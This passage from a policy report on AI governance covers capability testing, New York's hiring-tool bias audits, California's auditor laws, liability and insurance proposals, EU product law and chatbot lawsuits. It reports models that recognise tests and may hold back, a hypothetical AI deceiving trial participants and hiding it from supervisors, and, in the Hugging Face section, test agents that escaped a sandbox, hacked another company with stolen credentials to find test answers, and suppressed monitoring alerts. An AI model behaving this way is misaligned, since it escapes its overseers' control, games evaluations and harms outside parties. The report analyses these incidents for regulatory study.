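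A model that considers whether it is being tested isn't necessarily sure that it is, and the 96% figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior. It would help to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary work. A model that suspects a test everywhere may behave equally well everywhere, so the worrying case is a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary work.

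Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes reassuring results less reliable than alarming ones. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have noticed the test and held back. A developer that wants to release a model needs the reassuring result, and a law that accepts this result as proof of safety relies on weak evidence.

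One response is to monitor models outside tests as well. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Developers commonly have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The UK institute warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are also weakening.

### How dangerous is too dangerous?

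Testers would have no obvious pass mark even if models always performed at full ability. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) examines this problem in the 2023 first version of Anthropic's safety framework, which the company has since revised. The framework sorted models into levels loosely based on the safety levels for biological laboratories. Anthropic had to repeat its tests each time training compute grew fourfold, and if a model reached a higher level, the company had to strengthen its safeguards before scaling the model further.

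The framework defined a catastrophe as an event such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for these figures, and noted that a company could escape stricter rules by arguing for higher figures. California's SB 53 sets far lower figures, so an event could be a catastrophe under that law but fall far short of the framework's definition.

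Deciding how to respond to a rise from 10% to 30% in the laboratory task would take more than agreement on the number of deaths. The testers would also have to estimate three things the test does not measure: how many people might attempt an attack, how much harder making a real weapon is than the stand-in task, and what else might stop the attackers.

Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Its success depends on their skill and imagination, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Kasirzadeh suggests combining it with real-world monitoring and staged releases, where each stage would require evidence of safety from the one before. This would slow companies down, but it would not require anyone to foresee every attack.

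Few laws require developers to run capability evaluations. The clearest duty is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer only has to do the testing it promised in its safety framework.

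### New York City's bias audit

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers that use a covered tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have it audited within the year before they use it and publish a summary of the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

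The main number in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. Under the "four-fifths rule", American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 80 women to reach 0.80. Auditors make the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women.

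Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule, which is itself only a rule of thumb, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can publish it and keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad audit. Employers must still obey ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio could become evidence against them.

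### What an audit can miss

New York's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, which leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. The screening tool that passed 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 200 of 1,000 older ones has an impact ratio of 0.67 for the older group, but an auditor following the city's rules would not calculate it.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the recruiter interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, then 9% of the men and 1% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.11.

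Auditors often don't know who the applicants are. The city forbids them to guess an applicant's race or sex from other data, so they leave out people who did not answer. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found that 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. They worked out how far the missing people could move a result by supposing that all of them belonged to one group. If *s* people in the group passed out of *n* who applied, and *x* people did not answer, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

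*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

If 45 of 100 women and 50% of men passed, the ratio would be a comfortable 0.90. But if another 30 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's pass rate could be anywhere from 35% (45 ÷ 130) to 58% (75 ÷ 130). The ratio could be as low as 0.69 or as high as 1.15.

Under these bounds, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind the bounds is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still high enough to make a published ratio such as 0.85 unreliable where many applicants did not answer.

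The data can also have little to do with the employer. Auditors may pool records from several companies that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably published results from the same analyses. If there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so its result would have been much the same whether the tool was fair or biased.

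The people who commission and perform a bias audit have some freedom to choose data that makes a CV-ranking tool look good, although the tool itself, unlike an advanced model, does not detect that it is being tested.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Five months after the city began to enforce the law, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and for notices telling applicants about the tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Many of the other employers may have decided that the law did not cover them, so the low numbers do not prove that they broke it.

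Local Law 144 applies only if the employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can buy the same software, and the one that says its managers give more weight to interviews needs no audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that an employer stays outside the law by making sure human managers play the predominant role. Outsiders can't check whether they do, so researchers can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

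Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.60 may rather risk the fine than give evidence to future plaintiffs. The published audits may therefore show smaller disparities than the unpublished ones.

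Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the published ratios were above 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues, working with a larger and later collection, found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. These findings are largely compatible, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. The earlier study covered 386 ratios from 13 reports, so the remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for more than one per report.

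New York State's comptroller audited the city agency's enforcement of the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

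According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), enforcement may improve because the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and more money, and has generally become more aggressive. But stronger enforcement will not change the definition that lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. There is also no central collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them and found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers file every audit with the agency, which would publish them all in one place.

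### Testing systems in use

People who hold the sociotechnical framing often want to test more than the software. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* called for consultation with affected communities, testing before use and monitoring afterwards. When New York was writing its rules, the research institute Data & Society submitted its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which read the law as requiring employers to account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

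A fuller test of the CV-ranking tool would include recruiters and applicants. Researchers could give recruiters the same applications with and without the scores and compare whom they choose to interview. They could also ask blind applicants to complete the online form, and ask rejected applicants whether they understood the notice. An impact ratio measures none of this. A tool with a ratio of 0.95 may still shut out people who cannot use the form, because those people are missing from the data used to calculate the ratio.

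Such tests are slow and expensive, and their results apply to one employer at a time. A company that sells software to thousands of employers would reasonably object to repeating them for each customer. Testing on real applicants also raises an ethical problem, because it can keep someone from getting a job. The UK institute faced a similar problem when it gave the agents in its cyber test access to the real internet.

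Some people who worry about catastrophes want broader tests too. Kasirzadeh argues that several models, each harmless alone, could together cause a disaster, and that testing one model at a time misses dangers from models built into larger systems. A developer cannot find those dangers in its own laboratory, just as a vendor cannot find out there how a hurried recruiter will use a score. Both framings therefore recommend some form of testing in use, though for different reasons. Such testing cannot fully replace capability evaluations, because nobody should wait until a model is in use to find out whether it can help make a pathogen.

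### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates state-approved "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. If the catastrophic and sociotechnical framings are converging on the same kind of testing, these laws are a good place to look for evidence of it.

SB 813 began as a bill about severe risks. A 2025 version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had private bodies certify models. Each body would have needed a plan for dealing with cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

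A later version would have given the work to a state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. The final law has no commission, no list of harms and no presumption of reasonable care.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), refers only to "the risks posed by an AI system or model", so a body that tests whether models help with bioweapons could qualify, as could one that tests hiring tools for bias. The law's rules on participation are less neutral. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the state need only consult labour, consumer and civil society groups "as appropriate".

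A developer gains little from verification. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, which his office describes as a voluntary framework, and under its text nobody has to hire a verification organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This also applies to lawsuits over how someone used a system, so an employer, as well as a developer, could cite an audit.

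AB 1405 doesn't list harms either. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Such an audit could check a developer's safety framework under SB 53 or an employer's compliance with the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. AB 1405 doesn't seem to cover a capability evaluation that a developer buys only for its own information. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

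| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms? | Any risk from an AI system or model | Any that California law already regulates |
| Who must take part? | Nobody | Anyone who conducts or sells a covered audit |
| What does the audited company gain? | Evidence that a court may consider | A signed report, with no special weight in court |
| What happens to a bad auditor? | It can lose its designation | The state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general |

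AB 1405 has the stricter rules on independence. An auditor may not have financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and may not audit its own work. It also may not assign people who worked on the same subject for the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor's employees can report misconduct without retaliation. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

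An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company once the audit is finished.

SB 813 requires the state to consider independence, among other criteria, when it approves an organisation. The organisation may accept payment at market rates but cannot let its fee depend on the result. Neither law stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", but could not find a published audit in which it had failed a tool.

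The two laws therefore bring the framings together in one profession without creating a shared test. SB 813 started with catastrophe and became general. AB 1405 moved in the other direction, at least in its official summaries, where the early ones described existing law on automated decision systems and the last one cites SB 53. This is weak evidence of a change in thinking, since SB 53 may not have existed when officials wrote the early summaries.

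The group that advised on California's November proposals, which would make independent testing compulsory, offers somewhat better evidence. According to the Governor of California, its four members include Alondra Nelson, who helped to announce the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment. Newsom has told agencies to speed up both new laws. But by statute California has until 2028 to decide how it will approve verification organisations and until 2029 to open the register of auditors, so a testing requirement passed next year could take effect before the state has approved anyone to do the tests.

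## Liability: who can be made to pay, and for which harms

Under California's SB 813, an audit can become evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. But the injured person first needs a legal claim, which usually comes from tort law, the general law on compensation for injuries. Tort law applies to AI companies even where no AI statute does.

Under fault liability, or negligence, a company pays if its failure to take reasonable care hurt someone. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every precaution. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and rarely add to the list. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product, such as one with a bad design or a missing warning. The injured person must prove the defect but doesn't always have to prove carelessness.

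How these rules apply to AI is not settled. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) noted that American courts mostly didn't regard software as a product unless it came inside a physical product, and that there was little or no case law on general-purpose models.

### What each framing needs from liability law

A job applicant who sues over an unfair rejection may have lost only a few months' pay, and she has little evidence because the employer holds the records and the vendor holds the model. The company can almost certainly afford to pay her, but she needs access to the evidence, a lawyer willing to take a small case and a law that counts unfair rejection as a harm.

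The victims of a catastrophe would have very large claims, but the company might not have enough money to pay them. Suppose a company worth $100 billion develops a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

expected loss to society = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

expected cost to the company = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The company cannot lose more than it has, so it bears only a tenth of the risk it creates. If a $3 billion safeguard eliminates the danger, society gains a net $7 billion, while the company spends $3 billion to save $1 billion. Its managers might still buy the safeguard out of conscience or fear for the company's survival, but the threat of damages would not be enough to persuade them.

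Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law can supplement regulation of the most advanced AI but cannot replace it. They add that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a distant threat of damages will not deter a company that sees no danger.

### Making a company pay for more than it owns

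Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging companies for catastrophes that their AI systems risked but did not cause. In his example, an AI system recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving them, and hides the deception from its human supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add that sum as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million. The company can pay these damages, whereas it could not cover a $1 trillion loss.

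The punitive damages in this example are 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil accepts that these barriers are formidable but thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules on recklessness. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such estimates, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed.

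The more basic difficulty is that the company pays only if there is a near miss. If one in ten equally dangerous deployments produces a near miss and a lawsuit, the expected punitive damages in Weil's example are $200 million, a tenth of the risk. A court could raise the award to make up for this, but an award large enough to do so would bankrupt the company. Weil says the method works badly if disasters are unlikely to give any warning.

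Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before any harm occurs. Weil suggests requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the model, so insurers would in effect license models. In the example above, a $200 billion policy would raise the amount available to victims to $300 billion. The company's expected cost would rise from $1 billion to about $3 billion, still far below the expected harm of $10 billion, and probably no one would sell such a policy.

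According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), insurers want losses that occur at random, have a probability and size they can assess, and have an upper limit. Nobody has claims data on escaped models, and the worst case has no obvious limit. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company that injures its own customers already loses business. Trout therefore proposes requiring a few large developers to carry insurance for catastrophes only, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not insure itself through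 its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the idea but did not fund the research.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a precedent by capping the liability of American nuclear operators and requiring them to buy insurance up to the cap. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for advanced AI, in which only the developer would be liable, strictly but up to a limit. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public with the worst part of the risk. He thinks this was tolerable for nuclear plants because regulators knew how to make them safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI.

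The government could also be the insurer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of its danger. Nuclear operators paid for government cover according to their plants' maximum power, which gave them no reason to run a plant more carefully. A fee based on risk would reward caution only if the estimates were good. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving a company's own estimate out when calculating its fee.

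Under strict liability, victims don't have to show what a reasonable laboratory would have done, although a bankrupt company pays no more than it would under negligence. Weil argues that strict liability also encourages research into new safeguards, since a company can satisfy the negligence standard by following established practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it could discourage useful work, because developers would pay for all the harm from their models but receive only part of the benefit.

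Liability still does not cover some harms. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the examples of election interference, where no single person has a clear claim, and government use of AI, since states are often immune from lawsuits.

### A draft law for disaster victims

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give victims no right to sue, and Illinois's SB 315 appears not to either. These laws might still help victims indirectly, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that broke the promises in its published safety framework would therefore be easier to sue under ordinary law.

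A law based on the catastrophic framing can still give victims a right to sue. The Future of Life Institute is firmly committed to that framing, and the model bill in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of models above 10^26 operations strictly liable for catastrophes and let victims sue individually or as a class. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and void contracts that shift the cost to smaller companies. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified copies.

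The bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. If a court counted stolen money as property damage, the 12-month total would let victims of the 300 frauds of $5 million each, which may escape SB 53, add their losses together.

The threshold would also produce odd results. Victims' families would not have to prove carelessness or a defect if an accident killed 100 people, but they would have to rely on ordinary law if it killed 99 and caused no other large loss.

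### Europe's product law and the directive it abandoned

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product even when it doesn't come inside a device, which settles for the EU a question that troubled American courts. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

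Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient an overdose and she suspects its AI software. She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the pump was defective or that the defect caused her injury, as long as she shows that her version is likely.

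The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. According to its recitals, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not by themselves create a claim. A job applicant rejected after a tool ranked her CV therefore cannot claim compensation under the directive, even though the tool is now a product.

The directive is useful but limited for catastrophes. It drops an old rule that let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective items at €70 million or more. But only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, a family could claim for injuries, but a factory could not claim for lost production.

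The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would have helped the applicant more. It would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission cited a victim of discrimination in recruitment as someone the directive would help.

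In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Technology companies had opposed it, and the Commission was promising to simplify regulation. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, argued that the withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. The surviving directive fits the older idea of a dangerous product, for which Europe has had common rules since 1985. This is some evidence that existing law shapes the choice of instrument more than the framing does.

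### The AI LEAD Act and the chatbot laws

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would cover a small companion chatbot as well as a frontier model. A deployer could become liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could all sue.

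California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which users talk to as if to a friend. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured because an operator breaks these rules can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum award and the fees allow people to bring cases that would otherwise cost them more than they could recover.

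California's legislature gave injured people a right to sue in SB 243, its law on chatbots, but not in SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks, though Governor Newsom signed the two within about two weeks of each other. The framing may have contributed to this difference, but so may the fact that chatbot harms already had victims. Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for SB 243, while a disaster that hasn't happened has no comparable group of families to campaign.

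Harm to individuals doesn't guarantee them a right to sue. Colorado's act on automated decisions, for example, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who drafted the rules for it together with those for the state's chatbot law, HB 26-1263.

| | Which harms? | What must an injured person show? | Can they sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, damage to private property, loss of private data | A defect that caused the damage, with help from presumptions | Yes |
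| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Harm from any AI system | Usually a defect, missing warning or broken promise | Yes |
| California SB 243 | Injury from a companion chatbot | A breach of the Act that caused the injury | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Catastrophes | That the model caused the catastrophic harm | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophes | Not applicable | No |

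### Old law against chatbots

Families began suing before these laws existed. In 2024 Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used, in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She ruled that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

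In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California for product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Causation is the hardest part of such a case to prove, because a company can point to other reasons for a young person's despair.

State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty. Consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices, so a state can win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June, accusing the company of hiding ChatGPT's dangers. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would continue to improve them.

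The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a similar federal ban on deception, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It can obtain an order that changes how the company works, and the company risks penalties if it breaks the order.

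These cases apply flexible older rules to injuries caused by the combination of a product, a vulnerable user and a company's marketing. The sociotechnical framing describes such harms well. In November, California applied similar rules to an incident much closer to the catastrophic framing.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to a sandbox whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke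 into its systems with the help of stolen credentials.

The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and Hugging Face stopped it days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. KQED explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach because the breach did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

A coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter in August demanding answers (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena later that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He had told Bloomberg News in September 2025 that a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive about chatbot safety had "encouraged" him (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

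California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old rules. The state's unfair competition law covers OpenAI's allegedly misleading assurances that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community as a whole, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments do so because they threaten any computer connected to the internet. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave destructively. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give his office details of these incidents.

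Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case two years earlier, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and spreads around the world. They thought the developer might be liable for negligence, and that experts' and companies' warnings about misuse would make it harder to call such harm unforeseeable.

The state doesn't have to prove a catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky practices. If he succeeds, OpenAI will face greater consequences under the older law than it could from SB 53's fines.

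The suit's success is uncertain because public nuisance is a vague concept and courts disagree about how far it extends. California used it to make three companies pay $305 million towards removing lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to opioid painkillers. A court may also hesitate to call a company a nuisance over attacks that it did not order and that occurred during safety tests the public wants it to run. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

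Bonta is using those reports against OpenAI. According to Boone, he cites the company's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that negligence law could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, because plaintiffs could use the records. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes. A competitor could conclude from the lawsuit that it should keep fewer records. A clear duty to report would reduce this danger, because withholding the information would also be illegal.

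The suit will not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. The company's provable losses may be modest, since it stopped the attack itself. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement calling the incident a "warning shot". Weil uses the same phrase for events that he thinks should lead to punitive damages. Under his proposal, Hugging Face could have claimed for the much larger disaster that the breach might have become.

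### An expert panel's low expectations

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy on which measures would make developers reduce catastrophic risk. The panel judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three rounds in January and February 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers similar questions over several rounds and members can revise their views after learning what the others think.

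The panel was unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round it had become more sceptical about feasibility. It saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The panel considered comprehensive federal measures unlikely in the next five to ten years.

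A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that a measure would fail to prevent harm, because the panel also judged whether it could be adopted. Some of those political judgements now look wrong. Illinois has since required audits of frontier developers, and California's officials now recommend compulsory testing. The panel answered 17 months before the Hugging Face breach, which changed the politics in several states. Its preference for disclosure looks sounder, because officials know little about the other escapes. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers from lawsuits when they look for dangerous flaws in a company's models.

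## Executive orders and agency rules in the United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so most federal policy has come from presidents. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Joe Biden issued a long order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

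Biden and Trump had the same agencies and nearly the same statutes, but they warned of different dangers. Biden warned of biological weapons, discrimination and harm to workers. Trump has warned mainly of burdensome regulation, ideological bias in AI and losing the lead to China, and in 2026 he added cyberattacks. If how officials describe risk determines which regulatory instruments they use, those instruments should have changed a great deal after January 2025.

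### What Biden ordered

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security together in its first paragraph, but its later sections treat these harms very differently.

Section 4 of the order covers "dual-use foundation models", which are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security or public health. The order's examples of the danger are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to require companies to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests.

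Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, so officials would have known who could train such a model as well as who had said they would.

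Biden made these reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Critics thought he was stretching a law meant for military supplies. Still, companies only had to disclose information and did not need permission to train or release a model. Commerce proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

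Sections 6 to 8 of the order cover workers, civil rights and consumers. They mostly call for guidance and place no new duties on private employers or landlords. The Labor Secretary had to publish best practices for employers and advice for federal contractors on discrimination when hiring with AI. The housing department had to explain how fair-housing law applies to software that screens tenants. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators to consider using their powers.

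The president's legal powers explain much of the apparent link between framing and instrument, with compulsory reports for catastrophic risks and advice for discrimination. The Defense Production Act gave Biden authority over companies in matters of national defence, and no similar statute let him order employers to report on bias. The advice also had some force, because it explained how binding civil-rights laws already applied to AI.

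Biden had direct authority over federal agencies, and he went further in regulating their use of AI. Section 10 of his order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These practices were drawn partly from the non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and included public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice, and human reconsideration of adverse decisions.

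### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, turned this instruction into rules in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10. It distinguished "rights-impacting" uses, such as screening job applicants, from "safety-impacting" ones, such as controlling vehicles. Agencies also had to presume that election infrastructure, medical uses and biometric identification were covered, according to IAPP's *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*.

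Both categories depended on what an agency used a system for, so "safety" here had little to do with the catastrophic framing. A small program that steered a vehicle was safety-impacting even if training it had taken very little computing power.

OMB replaced the memo on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, which has a single category, "high-impact" AI. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a use of AI is high-impact if the output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. ML Strategies lists decisions on education, housing, insurance, credit and employment among the examples.

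| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
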